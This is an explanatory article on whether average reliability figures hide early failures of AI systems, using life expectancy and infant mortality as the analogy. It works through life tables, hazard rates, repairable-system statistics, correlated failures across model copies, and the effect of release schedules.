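# Whether an average reliability figure hides the early failures of AI systems, as infant deaths distort life expectancy

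## What does life expectancy at birth measure, and how do infant deaths pull it down?

Life expectancy at birth is the mean length of life in a population, counted from birth. Demographers and health agencies use it more than any other figure to compare the health of countries. In the United States it reached 79 years in 2024, the highest on record, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). The mean includes every newborn, even those who live only a few hours, so high infant mortality can pull it far below the age most adults reach.

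Engineers use similar averages to describe the reliability of machines, and people now use them for AI systems too, such as a driverless car's crashes per million miles. We can work out whether such an average can mislead in the way that life expectancy at birth does with some fairly simple arithmetic.

### A small life table

Demographers calculate life expectancy from a life table, which follows a group of newborns until the last of them dies. The table below is an invented example for 1,000 newborns in a society where many children die. In the first year, 250 babies die, at a mean age of 0.3 years. Those who reach their first birthday live another 50 years on average.

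| Age | Alive at start of band | Deaths in band | Years lived in band | Deaths per year lived | Further years expected at start of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,000 | 250 | 825 | 0.303 | 38.3 |
| 1–5 | 750 | 100 | 2,800 | 0.036 | 50.0 |
| 5–20 | 650 | 40 | 9,450 | 0.004 | 53.4 |
| 20–40 | 610 | 80 | 11,400 | 0.007 | 41.4 |
| 40–60 | 530 | 170 | 8,900 | 0.019 | 26.1 |
| 60–80 | 360 | 270 | 4,500 | 0.060 | 13.8 |
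| 80 and over | 90 | 90 | 450 | 0.200 | 5.0 |

(After the first year, the example assumes that deaths fall on average in the middle of each band, and that people who reach 80 live five more years.)

Dividing the number alive at age t by 1,000 gives the survival function, S(t), the share of the group still alive at that age. Here S(1) is 0.75 and S(60) is 0.36. Engineers use the same function for machines. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, defines it as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t.

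The hazard is the rate of death, or of failure, at a given age among those who have survived to that age. In symbols,

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t),

which is the speed at which the survival function is falling, divided by its present height. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, since it can change from one instant to the next. The "deaths per year lived" in the table are averages of the hazard over each band, and they can differ sharply from a plain count of deaths. The first year of life and the twenty years from 60 to 80 have similar counts, 250 and 270. But the infants' deaths fall within 825 years of life and the older people's within 4,500, so the hazard in infancy is about five times as high.

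Life expectancy at birth is the area under the survival function:

e(0) = ∫ S(t) dt, from age 0 to the highest age anyone reaches.

The reason is that only people who are still alive at a given age can add to the total of years lived there, and S(t) is their share. In the example the whole group lives 38,325 years, or 38.3 years per newborn. The same sum, started later, gives the remaining lifetime at age x, the mean further lifetime of those who have survived to that age (engineers call it mean residual life):

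e(x) = ∫ S(t) dt / S(x), with the integral starting at age x.

To see what the infant deaths do, it helps to split life at the first birthday. Of the 1,000 newborns, 750 live through the whole first year and 250 live 0.3 of a year each, which makes 825 years, or 0.825 per newborn. Three quarters of the newborns then go on to live 50 more years. So

e(0) = S(1) × e(1) + 0.825 = 0.75 × 50 + 0.825 ≈ 38.3.

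If no infant died, and those saved then lived as long as the other one-year-olds, life expectancy at birth would be 51 years. A quarter of the newborns die in infancy, and each of these deaths removes 50.7 years from the total (the 0.7 of a year left until the first birthday plus the 50 years after it). A death at 60 removes only about 14 years. Preventing ten infant deaths would therefore raise life expectancy at birth by about half a year, while preventing ten at exactly 60 would raise it by less than two months.

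Infant deaths have a large effect in real populations too. Ravikumar and Smaldone (2024), in *The Role of Infant Mortality in Closing the Life Expectancy Gap*, compared the countries that were richest and poorest in 1960. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the two groups fell from about 18 years in 1970 to about 7 in 2019. The researchers then recalculated the 2019 gap with infant mortality held at its 1970 level in both groups and life expectancy at age one changing as it actually did, and got 12 years. By this estimate, changes in the first year of life account for five of the eleven years by which the gap closed.

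National life expectancy figures, including the American 79 years, show how long newborns would live on average if the death rates of a single calendar year, at every age, never changed. They are not the mean lifetime of any actual group of people. Following a real generation to its end would take about a century, and Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, note that the data for it are usually missing or incomplete. Engineers have a similar problem, called censoring, over a shorter period when a test ends while some units are still working. They know only that those units lasted at least as long as the test.

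### When a one-year-old can expect more years than a newborn

In the example, a one-year-old has nearly twelve more years ahead, on average, than a newborn, though common sense suggests that a newborn has the most. How high does infant mortality have to be for remaining life expectancy to rise between birth and age one?

Let d be the share of newborns who die in the first year and L the years lived in that year per newborn. Since S(1) = 1 − d, the formula above becomes e(0) = (1 − d) × e(1) + L, and so

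e(0) − e(1) = L − d × e(1).

A newborn still has the first year to live, which is worth L, but also runs a risk d of losing all the e(1) years that would have followed. The one-year-old comes out ahead when that expected loss is greater than L, or in other words when

d / L > 1 / e(1).

The ratio d / L is infant mortality expressed as deaths per year lived. Where few infants die, L is close to 1, so the ratio is nearly the same as the share who die. In the example the ratio is 0.303, about fifteen times the threshold of 1/50, or 0.02, below which life expectancy at birth exceeds life expectancy at age one. If life expectancy at age one stayed at 50 years, infant deaths would have to fall from 250 to about 20 per thousand for the two life expectancies to be equal.

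Canudas-Romo and Becker (2011) derived this condition in *The crossover between life expectancies at birth and at age one* and searched historical life tables for the year each country met it. Iceland reached the crossover in 1960, Sweden in 1965, the Netherlands in 1967, Japan in 1970, France in 1975, England and Wales in 1977, the United States in 1979 and Italy in 1982. Infant mortality at the crossover was about 13 to 15 per thousand nearly everywhere. The American figures fit the formula closely. Infant mortality in 1979 was 13.5 per thousand, the inverse of which is 74 years, and life expectancy was 74.0.

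In Sweden, remaining life expectancy at age one was 6.7 years higher than at birth in 1850, but 0.8 of a year lower by 2000. Around 2005, Seychelles and Mauritius were the only African countries where life expectancy at birth had overtaken remaining life expectancy at age one. National figures also hid differences within countries. In the United States, life expectancy at birth moved ahead in 1974 for white women, 1977 for white men and 1996 for black women, but had not quite done so for black men by 2003.

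The crossover depends on how early deaths compare with later ones, so a country can also approach it because adult deaths rise. Reaching it therefore does not prove that a population is healthy. Russia crossed in 2001, when its life expectancy was only 65. Slow progress in infant survival had delayed the crossover, but adult deaths had risen in several decades, which lowered life expectancy at age one towards life expectancy at birth.

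Canudas-Romo and Becker show that the same condition holds for any age x, not just the first birthday, with the death rate between birth and x in place of infant mortality. In their example, 2 of every thousand babies in a rich country die in their first 28 days. Because that period is short, this amounts to about 24 deaths per thousand years lived. The inverse is roughly 42 years, well below a life expectancy of 80, so a 28-day-old baby can expect more remaining years than a newborn. The difference is only about a month by the formula above. A high early death rate changes the mean very little if it lasts only a few weeks and kills few.

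### Why a low life expectancy does not mean that few grew old

Few people in the example die in their late thirties, although readers often assume that a life expectancy of 38 in some past society means adults there died at about that age. Only 80 of the 1,000 deaths occur between the ages of 20 and 40, and 360 of the 610 people who reach 20 live to at least 60. The mean falls between the many deaths in early childhood and the many late in life, at an age when the risk of dying is close to its lowest.

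Roser (2020), in *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages*, puts life expectancy at birth in England and Wales at around 40 in the middle of the nineteenth century, yet a child who was five in 1841 could expect to reach 55. Child deaths explain why the figure at birth was so far below the usual age of death among adults. Roser's main point is that the fall in child deaths explains only part of the rise in life expectancy since then, because older people also live longer. A five-year-old can now expect to reach 82. Infant deaths don't affect the figure for fifty-year-olds, and it has still risen from 71 to 83.

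The problem persists today. The aid organisation Concern warns that high infant mortality can make life expectancy a poor guide to the health of older age groups, and cites Sierra Leone, where one child in ten dies before age five.

This is why demographers often report life expectancy at age 1 or age 5 beside the figure for birth. Age 5 can be the better choice where many toddlers die as well as infants. In the invented table, remaining life expectancy keeps rising after the first birthday, from 50.0 years to 53.4 at age 5. The disadvantage of newborns lasted far longer in the Netherlands in 1850, where life expectancy at birth was lower than remaining life expectancy at every age up to about 21, according to Canudas-Romo and Becker. But life expectancy at age 1 leaves out infant deaths, so it would be the same whether one infant in a hundred died or one in four. Canudas-Romo and Becker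 conclude that no single measure can fully describe mortality in a population, and recommend looking at infant mortality and later mortality together.

### "Infant mortality" in machines

Engineers took the term "infant mortality" from actuaries, the statisticians who calculate risks for insurers. IEEE's *Infant Mortality* explains that in electronics the term refers to the high failure rate of components that have just gone into service. The cause is usually a manufacturing defect too slight for the final test to catch, such as a thin spot in an insulating layer or an incomplete wire bond. The defective part soon fails under normal use. Manufacturers respond with a process called burn-in, in which they run new devices hot and at raised voltage for a while before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

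A plot of hazard against age is often shaped like a bathtub. The hazard starts high and falls during the early failure period, which NIST puts at several weeks to a few months for a typical product. It then stays roughly level for most of the useful life and climbs at the end as parts wear out. The human life table above has a similar shape, with a hazard of 0.303 in infancy, 0.004 in later childhood and 0.200 past 80, though the hazard is far from level in the middle.

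The hazard can fall at the start even if no unit gets better with age. Suppose a batch of 100 parts contains 10 weak ones, each with a hazard of 0.5 per month, and 90 sound ones, each with a hazard of 0.01. The hazard for the whole batch starts at 0.059 per month. After six months nearly all the weak parts have failed, and the hazard among the survivors has fallen to about 0.013, although each remaining part is as likely to fail as it was on the first day. Statisticians call such differences between units heterogeneity. *Continuous mixtures with bathtub-shaped failure rates* treats most populations of products as mixtures of a normal group and a defective one, and proves that some mixtures have a hazard with the full bathtub shape.

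The bathtub curve is one of several possible shapes. NIST presents it as the usual result for mechanical and electronic products, but it is rare in aviation records. In 1978 F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines sorted the airline's equipment by how the chance of failure changed with age, and found six patterns. Only 4 percent of the items followed the bathtub curve, according to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, and 89 percent never entered a wearout stage. A 2008 NASA maintenance guide lists these results alongside a 1973 Swedish study and a 1982 US Navy study, and the curve fits 3 to 4 percent of items in all three.

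These numbers are stronger evidence against the rising end of the bathtub curve than against its falling start. One of the six patterns has a high early hazard followed by a flat or very slowly rising one, and Nowlan and Heap thought it particularly applicable to electronic equipment. NASA adds that complex items frequently have some infant mortality, and that a scheduled overhaul can bring it back in a machine that had been running steadily. But Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue that in practice the hazard is unlikely to fall right from time zero. If they are right, the hazard may peak somewhat after service begins, and engineers should be careful about choosing a burn-in period from the textbook curve. They should use data on the product itself to find out whether it has an early failure period and how long that period lasts.

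The most common average in reliability work is the mean time between failures, which is exposure divided by the number of failures. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in hours, miles or tasks. If three pumps run for 4,000 hours each and break down six times between them, the mean time between failures is 12,000 / 6 = 2,000 hours. Its inverse, 0.0005 failures per hour, is the average failure rate. This rate doesn't depend on how old the pumps were when they broke down.

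The same division for the life table, 38,325 years lived by 1,000 deaths, gives the life expectancy at birth of 38.3 years. The two averages are equal there because each person dies exactly once. Reliabilityweb's *What is the bathtub curve?* notes that most equipment can "live/die many times" before it is scrapped, and an AI system can also fail repeatedly. NIST therefore reserves the word hazard for units that leave the population at their first failure. For a machine that engineers repair and return to service, it uses the rate of occurrence of failures, which counts every breakdown over the machine's life.

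## What counts as the birth, age and failure of an AI system?

A life table depends on facts that people rarely dispute: when a person was born, whether that person has died, and what counts as one person. The equivalent facts for AI systems are not settled. A model's age could be counted from several different dates, it can fail thousands of times and still keep running, and it may run as a million identical copies. Before asking whether AI systems fail early, we have to choose how to measure age, what counts as a failure, and what counts as one system.

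Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. A vendor who says only that a model is "99 percent reliable" has supplied none of these. The operating conditions include who uses the system, what inputs they give it and which tools it can call. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

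### Four clocks for one triage model

A hypothetical model ranks emergency patients by urgency and revises each patient's rank as test results come in. The vendor released it 18 months ago and updated every copy 12 days ago. Hospital A has used it for 14 months and hospital B for three days. This evening the model ranks one patient too low in each hospital, five hours after the patient checked in at hospital A and five minutes after at hospital B. In this example, "early" means within the first 30 days, or within half an hour of check-in when age is measured for a single patient.

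| Clock | Starts when | Age at hospital A's mistake | Age at hospital B's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | the vendor first sells the model | 18 months (late) | 18 months (late) |
| Update | the vendor installs the latest version | 12 days (early) | 12 days (early) |
| Arrival | the hospital starts using the model | 14 months (late) | 3 days (early) |
| Task | the patient checks in | 5 hours (late) | 5 minutes (early) |

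Hospital A's mistake is early only on the update clock, and hospital B's is late only on the release clock. Which clock to use depends on the suspected cause of the failures. If the update introduced a bug, failures should cluster early on the update clock. If hospital B's patients differ from those in the training data, failures should cluster early on the arrival clock. A model that makes more errors as notes accumulate would fail late on the task clock.

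Measuring a system's age from the wrong starting point can hide a real peak in early failures. Hospitals adopt a system at different times, so if age is counted from its release, failures in each hospital's first month would be spread across many ages. Counting age from the latest update creates a different problem when updates are frequent. If the vendor updates the model every 30 days, every failure falls within 30 days of an update, so a 30-day cutoff would count them all as early. An analyst would have to compare shorter periods, such as the first and fourth weeks after an update.

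Use may also be a better measure of age than days. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest counting the use cycles of a whole system, the calls made to an algorithm or the miles driven by a driverless car. A model used on every patient would process 12,000 cases in its first month at a hospital that sees 400 patients a day, and 600 at one that sees 20. If defects are found through use, the model at the busier hospital would leave its early failure period much sooner.

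Even the release date can be vague. The EU's AI Act has two possible dates for a system's legal birth, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system on the EU market, and "putting into service" is its supply for first use directly to the organisation that will use it. A model may be used with real patients before either date, because the Act allows temporary tests in real-world conditions that, under certain safeguards, count as neither. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds that developers regularly try out new versions on public comparison sites, in private previews for selected customers, and on some users of existing products. Like the burn-in of electronic parts, such trials can bring out some early failures before release, and a record that begins at release leaves those failures out.

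### Which event counts as a failure?

The number of times an AI model has failed depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that in one year hospital A's model ranks 900 patients wrongly, and four of them come to harm. The model also goes offline six times, and the vendor recalls it once to correct it, but nobody withdraws it for good. Its failure count for that year could be 900, four, six, one or zero.

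A "wrong answer" also needs a definition. A model may output a message that it cannot rank a patient and that a nurse is needed. A plain accuracy score would probably count this as a miss, but Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour if the model lacked the grounds for an answer. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. For more severe failures, the AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

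The choice of what counts as a failure also determines which data are available. In 2021 Hong and colleagues linked 72 of the 126 incidents in a public database to reliability, and 29 of the 72 involved deaths or injuries. The database draws on news reports, which are unlikely to cover an ordinary wrong answer. It can help identify causes, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody recorded how much the systems were used.

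A fall in failures may have little to do with the model. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a framework in which disturbances, such as noisy or unfamiliar data, arrive at some rate, and each has some probability of causing a failure. If hospital A sends the model 500 incomplete records a month and it misranks 2 percent of those patients, there are ten failures a month. That number drops to five if the vendor halves the error rate or if the hospital's clerks halve the number of incomplete records.

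### What "reliability" means for AI agents

The definitions are even less settled for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. In *New Paper*, a post announcing their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the industry doesn't have even a good definition of reliability. The classical definition is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition can't yet be applied directly to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The range of possible tasks is also unlimited, and the software and data around the agent keep changing.

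They propose twelve measures in four groups instead. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. They leave out outages because these depend on the servers rather than the agent's behaviour.

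These measures can differ greatly from a count of failures. For consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in three of the five runs scores 0.04, while one that fails all five scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. This makes sense if the aim is to separate consistency from ability, but a high score does not mean few failures.

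The measures also don't account for a system's age. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of releases. This compares newer models with older ones, as a demographer might compare people born in different years, but doesn't follow any model as it ages. They recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals to see whether an agent's reliability lasts. Pan and colleagues are more willing to use the classical approach now, provided engineers write down the failure, the conditions and the exposure for each system. Their approach is a more useful starting point for studying early failures because its definition includes time.

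### Failures that end a life and failures that recur

Permanent withdrawal is the only event at hospital A that is certain to end the model's life. Under the AI Act, a recall can mean returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the provider may later correct the system and bring it back. (The Act uses "withdrawal" differently, to mean keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market.) For events that end a model's life, the survival function, the hazard and life expectancy work as they do for people. Wrong answers, outages and most incidents are recurrent failures, because the model keeps running or returns after a repair and can fail again.

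For recurrent failures, NIST counts the failures one system has had by age t, written N(t). The average of N(t) over many similar systems estimates M(t), the mean cumulative number of failures by that age. The slope of M(t), written m(t), is the rate of occurrence of failures at age t. If M(t) climbs steeply at first and then flattens, the systems have an early failure period.

*Regression Modeling for Recurrent Events Using R Package reReg* (2021) explains that the estimate of M(t) adjusts for which systems are still being followed at each age, since some will have been observed for longer than others. Suppose 100 hospitals report 28 failures in their first month of use, and the 50 that have reached a second month report 14 in that month. The estimate of M at two months is 28/100 + 14/50 = 0.56 failures per hospital. Dividing all 42 failures by 100 hospitals would give 0.42 and make the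 second month look better than the first, although the failure rate was the same in both.

The rate of repeated failures, m(t), can change over time quite differently from the hazard of a first failure. Suppose 20 of the 100 hospitals have a poor data feed that causes an average of one serious misranking a month, and the other 80 average 0.1 a month. Nobody fixes anything, so these rates stay the same. Then m(t) is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 per hospital per month at every age, and M(t) rises in a straight line to about 3.4 by the end of the year.

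If an analyst records only each hospital's first failure, the hazard also starts at 0.28 per month. After three months, nearly all the hospitals with poor feeds have had a first failure and left the calculation. Among the 60 or so that remain, the hazard is about 0.11 per month. The analyst would see an early failure period even though the system had not improved. The batch of weak and sound parts showed the same heterogeneity effect, but here the system is still in service, and still failing, at the hospitals with poor feeds.

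This mistake is easy to make because "failure rate" can mean either quantity. The glossary of the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses the term for both and distinguishes them by whether the system is repairable. A single event can also belong to both types. If an agent deletes the file it was meant to edit, that may end the task, so a survival function suits the task clock. On the release clock, the same deletion is a recurrent failure of a model that carries on with other tasks.

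### Why a million copies are not a million lives

Copies of a model share their defects, whereas one infant's death from a heart defect puts the other infants on the ward in no more danger than before. Suppose a million copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. About 10,000 will fail every month, give or take a few hundred. Now suppose there is instead a 1 percent chance each month that a shared flaw disables all of them. The average is still 10,000 a month, but no copies fail in most months, and in about one month in a hundred a million users lose the system at once.

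Shared defects also reduce how much can be learned from many copies. If the failures of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a million copies and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 100.

Correlated failures also weaken the argument for backup copies. If one model misses 5 percent of urgent patients, three independent models with that same miss rate would all miss the same patient once in 8,000 urgent cases. Three copies of one model might all miss that patient nearly 5 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities as if their failures were independent.

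When many institutions use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated across them, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which summarizes a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Different products can have a similar problem if they share a base model or training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on the extent to which such systems reject the same people. The overlap is hard to express as one number, partly because two good models will agree on easy cases even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the result depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

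Copies of an AI system that share a defect can fail at different times. An outage or a bad update usually affects every copy at once, but a defect triggered only by a rare combination of drugs stays hidden until a patient with that combination arrives. If one patient in 100,000 has the combination, a single hospital with 100 patients a day would wait almost three years on average to see the failure. A thousand such hospitals would together see it about once a day. Wide use can therefore reveal defects within days of release, and one correction can then protect every copy.

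The number of independent lives depends on the cause of failure under study. If a bug arrives with an update, each version counts as one life, so a vendor with a million copies and 12 versions has 12 lives to learn from. If the problem is a poor fit between the model and the hospital, each hospital counts as one life, and if errors build up during a long case, each case does.

### Does an update make a new system?

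There are good reasons to reset a system's age to zero after an update. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, because the tests were done on a configuration that no longer exists. Schnurr explains that EU law also treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification" and calls for a new assessment of whether it meets the legal requirements.

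But most updates leave most of a system unchanged. Pan and colleagues themselves class a software change as a repair, which implies that the same system continues to exist, and they ask for new tests only of the affected parts. EU guidance on product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not change. And if every update reset a system's age to zero, a model with monthly updates would never be more than a month old, even if it had been failing for years.

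Whether a change legally creates a new system also depends partly on what the provider planned for in the original assessment. A planned change is not a substantial modification, so the same retraining could create a new system for one provider but not for another with a broader plan. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the coming rules provided their design does not change significantly. A large update could therefore end a system's exemption.

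In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. A routine, planned update to the first system changes its risk scores, and a ward alarm that relies on those scores becomes less accurate, although nobody has changed the alarm itself. The alarm's failures count as late if its age is measured from its own last update, but as early if it is measured from the first system's update.

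Engineers can treat a repaired machine as somewhere between new and old. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, reviews models that give a machine a virtual age, meaning the age of a never-failed machine in the same condition. A perfect repair sets the virtual age to zero. A minimal repair, such as replacing one small part, leaves it at its value just before the failure. Other repairs leave it somewhere in between.

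If a system fails most often when new, a repair that makes it "as good as new" can make it less reliable. Suppose the triage model misranks 10 patients per thousand when new and 2 per thousand after three months. An update that returned it to its original state would bring the rate back up to 10. *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) notes that the usual idea of a perfect repair suits machines that are at their best when new, not those whose failure rate starts high and falls. An update might also remove a defect for good and take the rate below 2. NIST allows for a repair to leave a system the same as new, better or worse.

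Lindqvist notes that if the hazard is constant, lowering the virtual age has no effect on failures. Data can therefore show whether an update makes a system young again, at least in terms of reliability. Time since the last update matters if failures per thousand patients jump after each update and then fall, but it can be ignored if they continue as before. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing N(t) before and after each correction, including changes that a self-improving system makes to itself. This requires records that link each failure to the version in use and the amount of exposure, and Pan and colleagues report that no such collection of field data yet exists for AI agents.

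## Does a single average hide early failures or exaggerate them?

A single average can exaggerate early failures or hide them, depending on what happens after a system fails. If operators retire each system when it fails, early failures can pull the mean lifetime far below what the survivors reach. If they repair the system and keep using it, the same failures may raise the average failure rate only a little, so new users who rely on that average will greatly underestimate the failures in their first weeks.

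### The same early failures, counted two ways

Suppose a system fails at a rate of 10 per 1,000 hours during its first 100 hours and 0.5 per 1,000 hours afterwards. If the first failure is final, the share still working after 100 hours is

S(100) = e^(−0.01 × 100) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.368.

Nearly two thirds of the systems have gone by then. The survivors face a constant hazard of 0.0005 per hour, so they last another 1 / 0.0005 = 2,000 hours on average. Counting the failed ones too, the average system works for 63.2 of the first 100 hours, which gives

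mean lifetime = 63.2 + 0.368 × 2,000 ≈ 799 hours.

If the failure rate had been 0.5 per 1,000 hours from the start, the mean lifetime would have been 2,000 hours. The higher rate in the first 100 hours reduced it by 60 percent.

If a technician repairs every failure and the system resumes at the age it had reached, we would expect 100 × 0.01 = 1 failure in the first 100 hours and 9,900 × 0.0005 = 4.95 in the next 9,900, or 5.95 over 10,000 hours. The average failure rate is then 0.595 per 1,000 hours, only 19 percent above the rate of 0.5 that applies after the first 100 hours.

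A buyer who relied on that average would expect about 0.06 failures in the first 100 hours, but the true expected number is 1, about 17 times as many. The average therefore hides early failures from new users and slightly exaggerates the risk to everyone after the first 100 hours.

For the repaired system, the bad start adds 0.95 failures (1 instead of 0.05) to the five it would have had anyway. A system that can fail only once has no later failures to average with the early one, and most of these systems fail before they reach their more reliable years.

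The length of the record matters too. Over the first H hours, the repaired system's average rate per 1,000 hours is

0.5 + 950 / H,

which is 1.45 for 1,000 hours, 0.595 for 10,000 and 0.51 for 100,000. Two suppliers could quote very different averages for identical systems just by watching them for different lengths of time. NIST writes the average failure rate as AFR(T1, T2), with the start and end of the interval attached, and suggests it as a target for a population over that interval. Without the interval, the number is hard to interpret.

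### Why an early death weighs more in a mean lifetime

Life expectancy weights each death by the years of life it removes, while an average death rate weights every death equally. In the invented life table, the 250 infant deaths therefore count about five times as much toward life expectancy as the 270 deaths between ages 60 and 80.

Sauerberg (2026), in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*, sets the two kinds of weighting side by side. If the hazard at each age x changes by a small proportion ρ(x), then

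change in e(0) = −∫ d(x) × e(x) × ρ(x) dx.

Here d(x) is h(x) × S(x), the rate at which members of the original group die at age x, and e(x) is the remaining lifetime at that age. An average death rate has a simpler form:

average rate = ∫ c(x) × h(x) dx,

where c(x) describes how the population is spread over the ages. For machines, c(x) is the distribution of exposure. Remaining lifetime doesn't appear in the second formula, so a failure in the first hour counts as much as one in the ten-thousandth.

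The same proportional fall in death rates can raise life expectancy more in one country than in another. Life expectancy in Lithuania rose by 3.7 years between 2009 and 2019. Sauerberg calculates that the same proportional changes in death rates would have added only 2.1 years in Sweden, where mortality was already lower.

Demographers can also add up the weights d(x) × e(x) over all ages to get the mean number of years that people lose by dying when they do. Zhang and Vaupel (2009), in *The age separating early deaths from late deaths*, calculated this loss for more than 9,000 human life tables, and in every one it was smaller than life expectancy at birth. The two figures were closest for Indian women in 1911–1921, who had a life expectancy of 23.3 years and a mean loss of 23.1. Zhang and Vaupel knew of two Chinese life tables from around 1930 in which the loss was larger, but they suspected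 bad data. They suggested that a loss greater than the mean lifetime might be common for some machines.

In the 100-hour example, the mean loss is about 1,500 hours, nearly twice the mean lifetime of 799 hours. The loss can exceed the lifetime because a system that fails at hour 50 loses about 1,250 further hours, and one that fails any time after hour 100 loses 2,000.

The ratio of the two numbers measures how strongly the mean lifetime responds to a change in the hazard. If engineers cut the hazard by 1 percent at every age, the mean lifetime in the example would rise by about 1.9 percent, and the average failure rate of the repaired system would fall by exactly 1 percent. In Sauerberg's combined 2019 life table for 27 countries, a 1 percent cut in human death rates would raise life expectancy by only about 0.13 percent.

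### When the two averages agree

A mean lifetime and an average failure rate can also carry exactly the same information. Imagine a population in which death rates never change and births exactly replace deaths, which demographers call a stationary population. If B people are born each year and live e(0) years on average, the population is B × e(0). Since B people also die each year, the death rate is

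B / (B × e(0)) = 1 / e(0).

By this rule, a mean lifetime of 799 hours corresponds to 1.25 failures per 1,000 hours. But the repaired system had only 0.595, although its failure rate at each age was the same.

The average failure rate depends on the mix of system ages. Suppose the operator of a large fleet replaces each failed system with a new one instead of repairing it. Every replacement must go through its first 100 hours, when the failure rate is higher. Once the mix of ages is stable, 7.9 percent of the fleet's operating hours come from systems less than 100 hours old, compared with 1 percent for systems that technicians repair and run for 10,000 hours. The average rate is then 0.079 × 10 + 0.921 × 0.5 ≈ 1.25.

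| What happens after a failure | Measure | With the bad start | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's life ends | Mean lifetime | 799 hours | 2,000 hours | −60% |
| A new system replaces it | Average rate per 1,000 hours | 1.25 | 0.5 | +150% |
| A technician repairs it and its age continues | Average rate per 1,000 hours, over 10,000 hours | 0.595 | 0.5 | +19% |

(A fall of 60 percent in the mean lifetime and a rise of 150 percent in the rate are the same change, since one is the inverse of the other.)

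In this example, restarting an AI system's age after a fix would double the average failure rate.

Few real populations are stationary. The United States has about 340 million people and a life expectancy of 79, so dividing population by life expectancy would predict about 4.3 million deaths a year. The actual number is a little over 3 million, because the country has more people at ages with low death rates than a stationary population would. Inverting a fleet's average failure rate to get a "lifetime" can mislead in the same way. If most systems in a fleet are a few months old, few are in their first hours, when failures are common, and few are wearing out, so inverting the fleet's low failure rate would give an unrealistically long lifetime.

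### How the release schedule changes the average

Software companies replace their products on very different schedules. Suppose two companies have models that fail 10 times per million tasks in the first two weeks after release and once per million tasks afterwards. One company replaces its model every 6 weeks and the other once a year, and use is steady throughout. Their averages are

(2 × 10 + 4 × 1) / 6 = 4 and (2 × 10 + 50 × 1) / 52 ≈ 1.35.

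The first company's average is three times as high, although the two models are equally reliable at every age. If a company releases a new version every T weeks, its average is 1 + 18/T. A company that released one every two weeks would never leave the early failure period, and its average would be 10.

The higher average correctly shows how many failures users suffer, because customers of the faster company see three times as many. But it is misleading as a comparison of how well the two companies build their models. It would also mislead a cautious customer who always waits two weeks before switching to a new version, because that customer would see one failure per million tasks from either company, as long as the old version remains available.

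The example also assumes that every release brings the same number of new defects, whatever its size. But six weeks of changes might introduce fewer defects than a year of changes. If the extra early failures were proportional to the time since the last release, the schedule would make no difference and both averages would be about 1.35. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the number of defects grows with the size of a release, which has to be measured.

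Growth in use can also shift the average. A new version often starts with few users and gains more over time. If the 6-week model handles a quarter as many tasks per week in its first two weeks as it does later, only 1 in 9 tasks falls in those two weeks. The average drops from 4 to 2 failures per million tasks, even though the model hasn't changed. A slow rollout reduces the number of early failures users see, but it also makes the early failure rate harder to see in the average.

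Growth has the opposite effect if early failures follow each customer's first use rather than the model's release. Suppose each hospital has 10 failures per million tasks in its first two weeks with a model and 1 per million afterwards. If the number of hospitals doubles every year, about 2.6 percent of use comes from hospitals in their first two weeks, and the average is 1.2 failures per million. If it doubles every month, those hospitals account for 27 percent of use, and the average is about 3.5. A vendor that is signing up customers quickly could look less reliable than one that isn't growing for this reason alone.

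### Standardisation for age

Epidemiologists face the same problem when comparing death or disease rates between a young population and an old one. In 2004–05, Australian health surveys found long-term circulatory problems in 12 percent of Indigenous Australians and 18 percent of all Australians. The Indigenous figure was lower because the Indigenous population was younger. In every age group from 25 upwards, these problems were more common among Indigenous people.

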